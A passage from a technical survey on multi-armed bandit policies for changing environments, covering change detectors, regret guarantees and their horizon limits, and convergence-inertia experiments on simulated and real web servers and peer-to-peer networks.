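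UCB1's exploration bonus may lead it to find an improved arm sooner, as it did within about 30 rounds in an earlier example. In that case, the detector has added little.

More forced exploration shortens the delay but leaves fewer rounds for the arm that looks best. For one expected change and a window of 800, Cao and colleagues' tuning formula sets $\gamma$ to 31 per cent, and collecting 304 rewards from an unused arm still takes about 4,900 rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the same formula gives about 3 per cent, and the delay grows to roughly 58,000 rounds. That is 6 per cent of the run, which is much easier to accept.

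Cao and colleagues prove a dynamic regret bound of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT\log T}$, where $L$ is the number of change points, but only if the policy can detect every change reliably. For a shift of 0.3 in the five-arm example, their condition requires a window $w$ of about 2,635 rewards. Successive changes must also be more than $w\lceil K/\gamma\rceil$ rounds apart, which is about 132,000 rounds with 10 per cent exploration ($\gamma = 0.1$).

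They argue that M-UCB works well even when these conditions fail. On Yahoo click data with six articles and 432,000 rounds, its regret was about 50 per cent lower than that of EXP3 and EXP3.S and 60 per cent lower than that of discounted and sliding-window UCB. This is weak evidence that the detector helped, because it can hardly ever have raised an alarm. All the changes in click rates were smaller than 0.1, so with a window of 800 the expected difference in clicks between the two halves of the window was never above 40, while the threshold was above 100. The advantage probably came from running UCB1 on all the data, with some forced exploration, in an environment that changed very little.

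Tolerating more false alarms speeds up detection only modestly. If the operator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in the five-arm example, the threshold for a window of 800 drops from 91 to 76, and the number of new rewards needed drops from 304 to 254. This may still be worth doing, because a false alarm makes the policy relearn only once, while a missed change can reduce reward by 0.3 per round until the run ends.

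### More sensitive detectors

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids a fixed window. To detect a fall from a reference mean $\mu_0$, it keeps a running total $S$ for each arm and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$S \leftarrow \max\{0,\; S + \mu_0 - r - \varepsilon\}.$$

A second total, with the signs reversed, detects rises in the mean. While the mean stays at $\mu_0$, the allowance $\varepsilon$ moves the total back towards zero. If $\mu_0 = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the mean falls to 0.5, the total grows by an average of 0.2 per pull and reaches an alarm level of 20 after about 100 pulls. But the operator has to supply or estimate $\mu_0$ and decide in advance which changes are too small to matter. Cao and colleagues avoid CUSUM because a bandit policy knows neither the old mean nor the new one.

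A generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test estimates both means from the data. It considers every way of splitting an arm's $n$ rewards into an earlier and a later part, and asks whether two separate means explain the rewards much better than one. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simple version raises an alarm if, for some split after $s$ rewards,

$$\frac{2s(n-s)}{n}\,(\hat\mu_{1:s} - \hat\mu_{s+1:n})^2 \ge \ln\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta},$$

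where the $\hat\mu$ terms are the average rewards before and after the split and $\delta$ controls false alarms. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* uses this threshold with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 rounds.

After 1,000 old rewards, the GLR test needs about 92 new rewards to detect a shift of 0.3, compared with 304 for M-UCB. Part of the difference comes from the GLR test's looser limit on false alarms. With M-UCB's limit, it would need about 135. Detection takes much longer for an arm that gets only forced pulls. After 5,000 rounds, such an arm has only 100 rewards on record, and with so few old rewards the test needs about 314 new ones, which take 15,700 rounds to collect.

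GLR is fast enough for a controller that acts once a minute, although Cao and colleagues also considered it too slow to compute because it checks every split. In simulations in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024), UCB1 with a GLR test took at most a few seconds for 100,000 rounds.

The same simulations show how many changes a detector can miss. The table gives the average number of alarms in 100,000 rounds with five arms. The policy combines a GLR test, forced exploration and klUCB, a refinement of UCB1. In the first problem, randomly chosen arms shift by 0.1 to 0.4. In the second, the worst arm becomes the best by a margin of at most 0.05.

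| Actual changes | Alarms, random shifts | Alarms, narrow lead changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 69 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 84 |

The policy missed most changes that gave a new option a narrow lead, but missing one adds little regret per round. It also missed most changes when they came every 100 rounds, which left too little time to collect evidence. Two versions without forced exploration had even lower regret. UCB policies already explore somewhat, which was apparently enough in these problems. It may not be enough for a service in which a long-neglected configuration improves while everything else stays the same.

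Most of these policies discard the data on all arms after an alarm on any one of them. Huang and colleagues defend this by arguing that checking whether the best arm has really changed takes about as much exploration as learning afresh. They also report that earlier attempts to reset only the changed arm had no clear advantage. Still, restarting is unnecessary when a bad arm has only become slightly worse.

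### Checking rejected arms on several time scales

M-UCB's exploration share depends on the number of changes, which an operator rarely knows. AdSwitch, by Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), does not need that number. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) calls AdSwitch the first policy with near-optimal regret when the number of changes is unknown. AdSwitch's dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{KLT\log T}$ for $L$ changes, and *Fast Change Identification in Multi-Play Bandits and its Applications in Wireless Networks* (2022) notes that this bound requires no precondition on $L$.

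AdSwitch rejects arms that look worse than the best one, then checks the rejected arms at random times. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes the schedule. For each rejected arm, the policy considers changes of several sizes $\Delta$, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. It starts a check for a change of size $\Delta$ with probability proportional to $\Delta$, and each check pulls the arm about $1/\Delta^2$ times in a row. In the five-arm example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a check for a change of 1/2 comes about every 450 rounds and takes four pulls, while a check for a change of 1/8 comes about every 1,800 rounds and takes 64. The policy therefore checks most often for large changes, which add the most regret per round. The probability of a check also rises with the number of changes detected so far, so the policy explores more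 in an environment that has changed often.

Huang and colleagues report that AdSwitch is much slower to compute than a GLR policy and that it did worse in earlier experiments than policies that ignore change.

AdSwitch still counts every change, even one that makes a bad arm worse. Suk and Kpotufe's META policy restarts only when no arm remains safe to play, which is the idea behind what they call significant shifts. It keeps a set of candidate arms, picks among them at random, and removes an arm once another has beaten it by a large enough total over some stretch of rounds. Because META compares arms with one another, a slowdown that affects all of them equally does not trigger a restart.

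To check on rejected arms, META schedules "replays", in which every arm becomes a candidate again. If an episode has lasted $s$ rounds, a replay of length $m$ (a power of 2) starts with probability $1/\sqrt{ms}$. After 10,000 rounds, a 16-round replay begins about once every 400 rounds and a 1,024-round replay about once every 3,200. Longer replays can reveal smaller differences between arms. If a replay rejects an arm, META also removes it from the main candidate set, and it restarts when that set is empty.

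Suk and Kpotufe prove dynamic regret of at most

$$C\,(\log T)^3\sqrt{(\tilde L+1)KT},$$

where $\tilde L$ is the number of significant shifts and $C$ is a constant. With $C=1$, five arms and no significant shift, this says nothing useful until the horizon is about 270 million rounds, because the trivial limit of $T$ is lower. They also give a modified version with smaller logarithmic factors. With its constants set to 1, the bound becomes useful at about 23,000 rounds, so the horizon a guarantee needs may depend heavily on details of the proof.

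### MASTER and its thresholds

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a single method that aims to do the same for many kinds of learning problem. It runs copies of an existing policy, such as UCB1 or a linear bandit policy, on several time scales. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, one copy covers the whole block, and each of the 64 slots of length 16 gets its own copy with probability $\sqrt{16/1{,}024} = 1/8$. Other lengths follow the same rule.

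The shortest copy scheduled for the current round picks the arm, and the others pause. Every new copy starts with no data, so it tries arms that the longer copies had rejected. Two tests then look for changes:

- When a copy finishes, MASTER compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate of the best reward since the block began. A much higher average suggests that some arm has improved.
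- In every round, MASTER compares the optimistic estimates with the rewards received since the block began. A shortfall larger than the original policy's regret guarantee allows suggests that an arm has become worse.

Either alarm restarts the procedure. Wei and Luo prove a dynamic regret bound of order $\min\{\sqrt{(L+1)T},\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\}$, where $V$ is the total variation, and the procedure needs neither $L$ nor $V$ as input. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) extends the scheme to systems that can measure the reward in only some rounds. If the system measures it in a tenth of the rounds, the paper's regret bound roughly doubles.

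Gerogiannis and colleagues object that MASTER's tests can't raise an alarm in any run of practical length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test compares quantities that differ by more than 1. The threshold of the first test is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\ln T}{\sqrt{T}},$$

which is 71 for 10,000 rounds. It falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds. The second test has a threshold a third as large, and by the same formula it could first raise an alarm at about 80 million rounds. These are best cases. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum at 143 billion rounds for just two arms. The regret guarantee stays above the trivial limit of $T$ until about $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds.

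How much this matters depends on how long each round takes. At one decision a minute, 1.24 billion rounds take over 2,300 years. An advertising system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would complete them in two weeks, but would need more than four years to complete 143 billion.

The simulations match the calculation. MASTER raised no alarms in any of the 100,000-round problems, and its regret was close to that of a policy that restarted at random in 5 per cent of rounds. An engineer could lower the thresholds until the tests raised alarms, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

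The guarantee is now in doubt because *DARLING* (2026) reports an error in the part of the proof that divides each block into nearly stationary intervals, and finds no easy way to repair it. The stated rate may still be correct, but it needs a new proof before anyone can rely on it. The error doesn't affect the results for AdSwitch and META, which have their own proofs.

### The modular alternative

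Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli are also among those who developed the main alternative. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* combines any suitable stationary policy with a GLR or similar test, and restarts the policy after each alarm. If the stationary policy's regret over $n$ rounds is at most $R(n)$, the combination has dynamic regret of order

$$(L+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{L+1}\right) + \sqrt{N(L+1)T},$$

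ignoring logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of arms in the forced-exploration schedule. The first term is what the policy would lose if it restarted exactly at the change points, and the second pays for forced exploration.

The operator doesn't have to know $L$, because the schedule explores more after each restart. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) also removes this requirement, but with a policy that explores often just after a restart and less often as time passes.

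In a linear bandit, the schedule needn't include every arm. If ten features describe the 42 configurations of a web server, ten well-chosen configurations are enough, because any change in the effect of the features alters the mean reward of at least one of those configurations. But if the change in mean reward is small for all ten, the detector will be slow.

The method had lower regret than its competitors in simulations of nine kinds of bandit problem, each with 50,000 rounds and an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes. Its lead was largest when changes were rare. It did well under slow drift but not under fast drift. In a linear bandit whose parameters moved at random by up to 0.1 or more per round, a discounting policy that knew the true amount of variation outperformed it. Detecting a change helps little if conditions change again before the policy can learn from the restart.

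These results support the detector more than the theory. In the linear-bandit tests, the published schedule puts about 165,000 rounds between the first and second cycles of forced exploration, more than three times the length of the run. So nearly all the alarms must have come from a practical variant of the method, which also tests the rewards from the stationary policy's choices.

The guarantee has a horizon problem too. It requires the first change to come after more than

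$$2m\sqrt{NT}\,(\ln T)^2$$

rounds, where $m$ is the number of rewards per arm that the detector needs beforehand. For two arms and $m = 100$, which is modest for a shift of 0.3, this is longer than the entire run unless $T$ is at least 27 billion. MASTER's critics have thus not produced a guarantee that covers ordinary runs either. But their detector does raise alarms in runs of 50,000 rounds, whereas MASTER's tests can't, and for an operator that is the more important difference.

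### Keeping both kinds of regret low

Forced exploration adds regret without any benefit if nothing changes. Qian and Wei describe this trade-off as a choice of exploration rate. Over $T$ rounds, a policy can explore in only about $1/\sqrt T$ of them if it is to keep ordinary regret near $\sqrt T$. When the run has $S$ stable segments, it generally has to explore in about $\sqrt{S/T}$ of the rounds to keep dynamic regret near $\sqrt{ST}$. For 10,000 rounds and 100 segments, the rates are 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

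They avoid this problem because exploration can earn back the reward it loses. Suppose one arm always yields a reward of 0.5, and a second usually yields 0 but may yield 1 for up to half of each 100-round period. There are 100 such periods. If the second arm never improves, trying it in 10 per cent of rounds loses 5 per period, or 500 in all, well above the target of about 100 for ordinary regret. If it improves for 50 rounds in every period, never trying it results in dynamic regret of 2,500, against a target of about 1,000. In that case, a policy that explores will usually find the improvement within about ten rounds and earn roughly 20 more per period than the first arm would have. This gain more than makes up for the exploration losses, so the policy's ordinary regret is negative.

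Exploring is therefore worthwhile exactly when neglected arms improve. The policy doesn't know in advance whether they will, so Qian and Wei use a method called Blackwell approachability to adjust how often it explores and keep both kinds of regret within their targets. Their proof assumes that rewards are noise-free and fixed in advance, and that the number of changes is known. If the environment can respond to the policy, no policy can achieve both targets, because an adversary can make the second arm bad again as soon as the policy discovers that it has improved.

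Mengxiao Zhang's EXP3.S-based algorithm, described earlier, keeps only one of these requirements, that the rewards be fixed in advance. Its guarantee includes the case of zero switches, so it covers ordinary regret as well as dynamic regret.

Both results use $\sqrt{KT}$ as the target for ordinary regret, which leaves plenty of room for exploration. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, the target is about 224. If rewards have no noise and the policy knows that nothing will change, it can try each arm once and lose no more than about 5. Xiaojin Zhang proves that, even with noise-free rewards, no single policy can match, for every limit on the total variation, the regret that a policy could achieve if it knew that limit. In the worst case its regret is higher by a factor of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$, or nearly seven in this example, ignoring constants.

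## Convergence inertia and tests on simulated and real servers

Many of the guarantees above become useful only after a policy has run for millions or billions of rounds. A service that makes one decision a minute makes about half a million a year, so an engineer choosing its policy has to rely largely on experiments. Alberts and Gerostathopoulos (2022), in *Measuring Convergence Inertia*, propose a measure for such experiments. It compares how often a policy picks the best arm when a context returns with how often it did so when that context first occurred.

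### The definition

Suppose a policy runs for $H$ rounds. A time range $[s, e]$ runs from $s$ to $e$ and has length $e - s$, so $[0, 20]$ covers the first 20 rounds. The policy's convergence in a time range is the share of rounds in which it picks the best arm:

$$\text{conv}([s,e]) = \frac{T_{i^*}([s,e])}{e-s}.$$

Here $i^*$ is the arm with the highest reward in that range, and $T_{i^*}$ is the number of times the policy picks it there. Single rewards are noisy, so "highest reward" must mean the highest mean reward in the current context.

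Convergence inertia is the difference in convergence between two time ranges of the same length $d$, where $s_1 < s_2$:

$$\text{inertia}(s_1, s_2, d) = \text{conv}([s_2, s_2+d]) - \text{conv}([s_1, s_1+d]).$$

Both ranges belong to the same context, with at least one other context between them. Setting $s_1 = 0$ makes the first range a cold start, with no earlier experience. A negative score then means that the policy did worse when it returned to the context than it had from scratch, while a positive score means that its experience helped. The name can be misleading, because a policy with a lot of inertia in the everyday sense gets a large negative score.

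The following sequence is made up to illustrate the calculation. One server is the best arm in light traffic and three servers are the best in heavy traffic.

| Rounds | Context | Servers picked in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Light traffic | 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 11–20 | Heavy traffic | 1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 21–30 | Light traffic | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |

The policy picks one particular server in eight of the first ten rounds and four of the last ten, so inertia(0, 20, 10) is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. With $d = 5$, the two shares are 0.6 and 0, so inertia is −0.6. If the first range instead starts after round 5, when the policy has already settled, inertia(5, 20, 5) is −1, the lowest possible score. All three scores come from the same run, so an inertia score means little unless the engineer also knows $d$ and the starting points.

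Alberts and Gerostathopoulos also set a threshold for calling a policy converged. With $k$ arms, its convergence must be at least $\lceil k/2 \rceil / k$ over successive time ranges of a fixed length. This is 2/3 for three arms but only 1/2 for two, which a policy would reach on average by picking at random, so an engineer comparing two configurations needs a stricter threshold. The inertia score doesn't use the threshold.

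### From unknown unknowns to a measurable delay

Alberts and Gerostathopoulos argue that unknown unknowns matter most when they interfere with the system's goals. A bandit policy observes such an event only as a change in rewards. How quickly it recovers depends on how much it learned in the old context and how it combines old and new rewards. Convergence inertia measures the combined effect of these two factors.

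In their design, the self-adaptive system uses a bandit policy only as a fallback. Its planning step first looks for a plan that suits the situation and, if it has none, runs the policy for a limited number of rounds. A context shift can disrupt the policy's search for a good action.

A context shift hidden from the policy can simulate an unforeseen event. But inertia compares two visits to the same context, so it measures how the policy handles a return to familiar conditions. In the made-up sequence, the new context is the heavy traffic in the middle, and the score doesn't include the policy's choices there. An engineer could score them by also running the policy from scratch in heavy traffic and comparing its early choices there in the two runs. This test would be closer to the problem that motivated the measure.

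### The SWIM experiment

The experiment uses SWIM, the simulated web application described earlier, which can run much faster than real time. Moreno and colleagues report that a laptop simulated 18 hours of traffic, with 29 million requests to 60 servers, in five minutes. The controller has to run inside the simulation to reach this speed, so Alberts and Gerostathopoulos added a way to embed their Python code in SWIM. They tested 20 combinations of policy and parameter value, 30 times each, in three scenarios. That much traffic would have taken more than seven months on a live server, but would take about a day at the speed of the laptop simulation.

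The arms are 3, 8 and 13 servers, and every response includes advertising. Alberts and Gerostathopoulos spaced the numbers widely because the policies could not easily distinguish the rewards of more similar configurations. Each round lasts 60 seconds of simulated time.

Traffic averages 60 requests per second in one context, A, and 80 in the other, B, and fluctuates by up to 10 per cent either way. Three servers can handle A, but B needs at least five. The best arm is therefore 3 servers in A and 8 in B, and 13 servers are wasteful in both. Every run goes from A to B and back to A. In the scenarios' names, X stands for a long context and Y for a short one.

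| Scenario | Rounds in A | Rounds in B | Rounds back in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXY | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| XYY | 110 | 20 | 20 |
| YXY | 20 | 110 | 20 |

Inertia compares the last 20 rounds with the first 20, so $d$ is 20 throughout.

The reward is a modified version of SWIM's utility function. Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation* (2017), give a function of this general kind for a simulated auction site with the same two controls, the number of servers and the dimmer. Per unit of time, it is

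$$U = \begin{cases} aR_O + c(s_{\max} - s) & \text{if responses are on time and } q = 1,\\ a\,(qR_O + (1-q)R_M) & \text{if responses are on time and } q < 1,\\ \min(0,\, a-\kappa)\,R_O & \text{if responses are too slow.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the request rate, and $q$ is the share of responses with optional content. A response earns $R_O$ with that content and a smaller amount $R_M$ without it. The site uses $s$ of its $s_{\max}$ servers, each costing $c$, and $\kappa$ is the highest expected request rate per second.

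This function ranks speed first, then optional content, then cost. A bandit policy learns little from it when the service is overloaded, because the penalty in the last line depends only on the traffic. The penalty is the same whether the response time is just over the limit or ten times longer, and however many servers are running. Alberts and Gerostathopoulos made server cost count in every round and gave each objective a weight. They also capped the response time used in the calculation, so that the lowest possible reward mirrors the highest.

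To suit the bandit model, the experiment also detects and clears any backlog of requests before the policy continues, which a live service cannot do. Overloaded servers build up these backlogs, and a backlog left by one arm can make the next arm look bad.

The stationary policies are epsilon-greedy, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.8, and UCB Tuned, a variant of UCB1 that also accounts for the variance of each arm's rewards. The non-stationary policy is Discounted UCB, with $\gamma$ from 0.89 to 0.997. A policy that picks at random is a baseline.

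The last policy, EXP4, extends EXP3 by assigning weights to "experts" and choosing which expert's advice to follow. The experts in this experiment are two stationary bandit policies, one trained beforehand in each context. A learning rate $\eta$, from 0.04 to 0.8, controls how quickly EXP4 shifts weight between them. Alberts and Gerostathopoulos class EXP4 as contextual, but here it has to infer from the rewards which expert suits the current traffic. The designers use their knowledge of the contexts only to set the number of experts and train them, but this means that neither context is an unknown unknown for EXP4.

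### What each policy did

The table gives averages over 30 runs for some of the settings. Overall convergence covers the whole run, with each context weighted by its length, and is averaged across the three scenarios.

| Policy | Convergence, first 20 rounds | Inertia, XXY | Inertia, XYY | Inertia, YXY | Average inertia | Overall convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
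| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.21 | −0.40 | −0.23 | 0.58 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ | 0.46 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| UCB Tuned | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.31 | 0.68 |
| Discounted UCB, $\gamma = 0.89$ | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Discounted UCB, $\gamma = 0.97$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Discounted UCB, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.49 | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.61 |
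| Discounted UCB, $\gamma = 0.995$ | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Discounted UCB, $\gamma = 0.997$ | 0.50 | −0.47 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.65 |
| EXP4, $\eta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | −0.22 | 0.09 | −0.29 | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| EXP4, $\eta = 0.8$ | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.25 | 0.62 |

The random policy learns nothing, so its true inertia is zero. It scored −0.04 in one scenario, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little. The random policy scores well because it has nothing to unlearn, so a good inertia score alone is not enough to judge a policy.

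**UCB Tuned** has the best overall convergence but the worst average inertia. Its convergence after the return to A is its convergence in the first 20 rounds plus its inertia. In XXY this is 0.50 − 0.50, or about zero, so the policy hardly ever picked the best arm in the 20 rounds after the return. Its convergence after the return averaged 0.18 across the three scenarios, well below that of the random policy.

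The return to A is difficult for a settled policy because nothing visibly fails. Eight servers can still handle the lighter traffic but cost more than necessary, and the policy has to try three servers again to discover that three is now the better choice. In an earlier example, UCB1 took about 30 rounds to make such a discovery after 1,000 rounds without a shift. Here the run ends after 20 rounds, so the score doesn't show whether a policy would have recovered in round 25 or needed hundreds of rounds.

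**Discounted UCB** shows the trade-off most clearly, because only its memory changes from row to row. With $\gamma = 0.89$, it remembers about nine rounds, too few to compare three arms reliably, and does little better than random choice. With $\gamma = 0.997$, it remembers about 330 rounds, longer than any of the runs, and its results are close to those of UCB Tuned. Increasing $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.99 improves overall convergence by 0.10 but worsens inertia by 0.07. A further increase to 0.995 improves convergence by only 0.03 and worsens inertia by another 0.14.

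Alberts and Gerostathopoulos prefer a discount factor of 0.99 if shifts are frequent, but they reached that preference after comparing six values on the same runs, whereas an operator would have to choose before seeing any results. The rule from Garivier and Moulines gives 0.97 or 0.98 for two changes in 150 or 240 rounds, respectively, so an operator who correctly expected two shifts would have done reasonably well. Even 0.99 isn't safe in every scenario, since it scored −0.18 in XYY.

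**Epsilon-greedy**'s apparent gain in robustness to the shifts in XXY as $\varepsilon$ rises is mostly an illusion. If the arm with the highest sample mean is the wrong one in every round, the policy picks the best of the three arms only through random exploration, in a share $\varepsilon/3$ of rounds. If that arm is always the right one, the share is $1 - 2\varepsilon/3$. The next table compares these two limits with the policy's convergence after the return to A, again calculated by adding inertia to the first-20 figure.

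| $\varepsilon$ | Limit if always wrong | After the return, XXY | After the return, XYY | Limit if always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The match is very close. In XXY, the policy favoured the wrong arm for nearly all of the last 20 rounds, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The inertia score improves from −0.50 to −0.22 with more exploration because the policy converges less to begin with and picks the best arm more often by chance. In XYY, the 110 rounds of A outweighed the 20 rounds of B, so the policy favoured the right arm almost throughout, as expected of a policy that averages all its rewards.

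The limits also show that epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 or more can't sustain a convergence of 2/3, the chapter's threshold, even in a context that never changes. The experiment doesn't include the more usual value of 0.1. If the pattern above holds, that value would raise convergence in stable conditions but reduce it to about 0.03 after the return in XXY.

**EXP4** does well when A is long and B is short, and very badly otherwise. In YXY, its convergence after the return is 0.03 with $\eta = 0.8$, although one of its experts was trained for that context. After 110 rounds of B, EXP4 gives nearly all its weight to the other expert, and this lead takes time to wear off, as it does with EXP3.

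### Why good convergence and bad inertia go together

Non-stationary policies had better inertia, while stationary policies tended to have better overall convergence. These two main findings are compatible because the measures cover different rounds. In XXY, the 20 rounds after the return make up only 8 per cent of the run. UCB Tuned almost never picks the best arm in those rounds, but its convergence over the whole scenario is still 0.72, or about 173 of the 240 rounds. Discounted UCB with $\gamma = 0.97$ picks the best arm in about half of those last 20 rounds, but in only about 120 rounds of the whole run.

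Both results occur because UCB Tuned increasingly favours one arm, which helps while the context lasts but hurts when it changes. In XXY, it picked the best arm in 97 per cent of rounds in context B. Its overall figure therefore implies a rate of about 60 per cent for the first 110 rounds in A, where the arms were harder to tell apart, so much of its good overall performance comes from B.

The second finding is also limited, because it rests mainly on UCB Tuned. Epsilon-greedy is stationary too, but its overall convergence was between 0.40 and 0.58, below that of Discounted UCB with $\gamma$ of 0.99 or more. The finding therefore doesn't support recommending stationary policies as a group.

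The better policy depends on how often the context shifts. As a rough illustration, suppose UCB Tuned picks the best arm in 19 per cent of the first 20 rounds after each shift and in 80 per cent of later rounds, while Discounted UCB picks it in 50 per cent of all rounds. UCB Tuned would then pick the best arm more often overall if contexts lasted longer than about 41 rounds. But a stationary policy tends to recover more slowly the longer it has run, so this break-even length would rise with every shift. Alberts and Gerostathopoulos leave such long runs to future work.

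They advise operators to choose a policy based on the kind of failure the system can tolerate. A stationary policy may be the better choice if the system can survive an unbroken series of poor decisions after a shift. Otherwise, the operator should accept somewhat lower convergence in stable periods to get a smoother recovery.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The direction of the shift matters a lot. Picking eight servers in context A wastes money, while picking three in context B overloads the service. Both errors count equally against convergence, but the inertia scores only cover returns to A. Runs in the order B, A, B would have measured how long a policy leaves users with slow responses, which many operators would care about more. The policies might also rank differently, because the arm in use would fail visibly after the return to B.

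Every shift was abrupt and changed traffic by the same amount, from 60 to 80 requests per second or back. Alberts and Gerostathopoulos say they did not examine the size of shifts. Their traffic was synthetic, although SWIM can replay recorded web traffic. The runs had only two contexts and no more than 240 rounds, so they also provide little evidence about slow drift, a third context or a service that has been stable for months.

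The experiment also tests a narrow range of policies, with no sliding window, no change detector and no policy that observes the traffic directly. Alberts and Gerostathopoulos suggest that LinUCB, which uses measured features of the context to estimate each arm's reward, might do better than EXP4. They left it out because its extra information would make the comparison unfair. That is reasonable in a test of learning from rewards alone, but an operator who can measure traffic has no reason to withhold the measurements from the policy.

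### The Emergent Web Server

Tests on SWIM don't show whether the same policies would work on a real server with many more arms. The Emergent Web Server handles real web requests and can replace its own components while it runs. According to Rodrigues Filho and colleagues, it has 42 configurations. It can assign requests to threads in two ways, and with either one it can send files as they are, compress them (two methods), cache them (six methods) or do both (12 combinations), which gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 6 + 12) = 42.

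Many configurations therefore share components, which a policy can exploit. Rodrigues Filho and colleagues describe a 2016 study that combined Thompson sampling with a regression on the components. This policy found the best configuration for a workload after trying between 6 and 20 of the 42. A later study used UCB1, which treats all configurations as unrelated. UCB1 moved towards the best configuration but kept retrying inferior ones. That study ran a separate experiment for each workload, so UCB1 never carried old estimates into a new workload.

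The 2025 comparison of UCB1 and epsilon-greedy by Rockembach and colleagues, whose results appear earlier, has a similar gap. They credit UCB1 with adjusting to changes in request behaviour, but they kept the type of workload the same throughout each run, scheduled no shift, and recorded no round at which one happened, so nobody can calculate recovery time or inertia from the runs. Some configurations served images much faster than text, so in the mixed workload a change in response times might only reflect which requests arrived.

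Anyone repeating the study should also check the reward. The reported comparison used response time alone, but one of the published listings combines response time (weighted 40 per cent), throughput (30 per cent), processor use (20 per cent) and memory use (10 per cent).

A true shift would severely test epsilon-greedy with 42 arms. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the policy tries any particular configuration at random about once every 420 rounds. In a run of 500 rounds, it would retry most configurations about once after the initial pass. If a change in traffic made one of them the best, the policy would probably need most of another run before trying it. UCB1 might do better, but only if its exploration bonus were scaled to the rewards.

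Measuring inertia on this server would also require a longer window than the 20 rounds used with SWIM. Both policies begin by trying each of the 42 configurations once, so a cold start measured over 42 rounds has a convergence of exactly 1/42, or about 0.02. A policy that picked the best configuration in only 10 per cent of rounds after a return would then get a positive score of 0.08. The cold start is a meaningful standard only if the window is much longer than the initial pass.

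### Twenty clients choosing servers at once

In the tests above, a single policy controls one service. In *Online Learning Based Server Selection in Peer-to-Peer Content Delivery Networks* (2026), Hosseini, Shippey and colleagues study what happens when many policies share the same servers. These servers, called peers, are devices such as home routers that use their spare capacity to deliver videos and other files. Each client downloads a file in chunks and picks a set of peers for every chunk. It observes the bandwidth it gets from each peer, but not the peers' capacities or how many other clients they serve.

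The simulation has 20 clients and six peers, and each client normally uses two peers at a time. A peer divides its capacity equally among its clients. If peer $j$ has capacity $C_j$ and serves $N_j$ clients, a client using the set of peers $S$ receives

$$\sum_{j \in S} \frac{C_j}{N_j}.$$

In one setting, the capacities are 10,000, 1,000, 100, 30, 10 and 1 megabits per second. In the other, they are all between 420 and 510. Hosseini and colleagues compare EXP3, Thompson sampling and BROAD, a policy that changes its probabilities gradually and uses predictions of the next round's losses. The baselines are random choice and a central controller that knows all the capacities. They average the results over 30 runs.

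The paper describes its tests as covering stochastic and adversarial settings, but the simulations don't include an adversary, which EXP3 and BROAD are designed to withstand. Conditions in the simulations either stay fixed or change as clients randomly arrive and leave.

A client's rewards can vary even when capacities are fixed, because the other clients are learning too. The central controller looks for a Nash equilibrium, an allocation in which no client can gain by switching peers if the others don't switch. With the unequal capacities, one such allocation has all 20 clients on the fastest peer, where each gets 500 megabits per second. Nineteen of them also use the second-fastest peer and get another 53 each, while one also uses the third and gets another 100. If a second client moved to the third peer, it would get 50 instead of 53.

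When capacities were unequal, EXP3 came closest to such an allocation and did so fastest. Thompson sampling settled more slowly, and BROAD hardly settled. Hosseini and colleagues also measure fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 if all clients get the same bandwidth and 1/20 if one of 20 clients gets everything. EXP3 came close to 1, while BROAD stayed at about 0.6. When capacities were nearly equal, the policies differed little.

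Total throughput was near capacity for all the policies, but this is poor evidence that they learned anything. In this model, total throughput is the combined capacity of every peer that has at least one client. If 20 clients each pick two of six peers at random, a given peer is idle in only about one round in 3,300. Random choice therefore uses almost all the capacity but shares it badly, so the fairness and stability results are more informative than total throughput.

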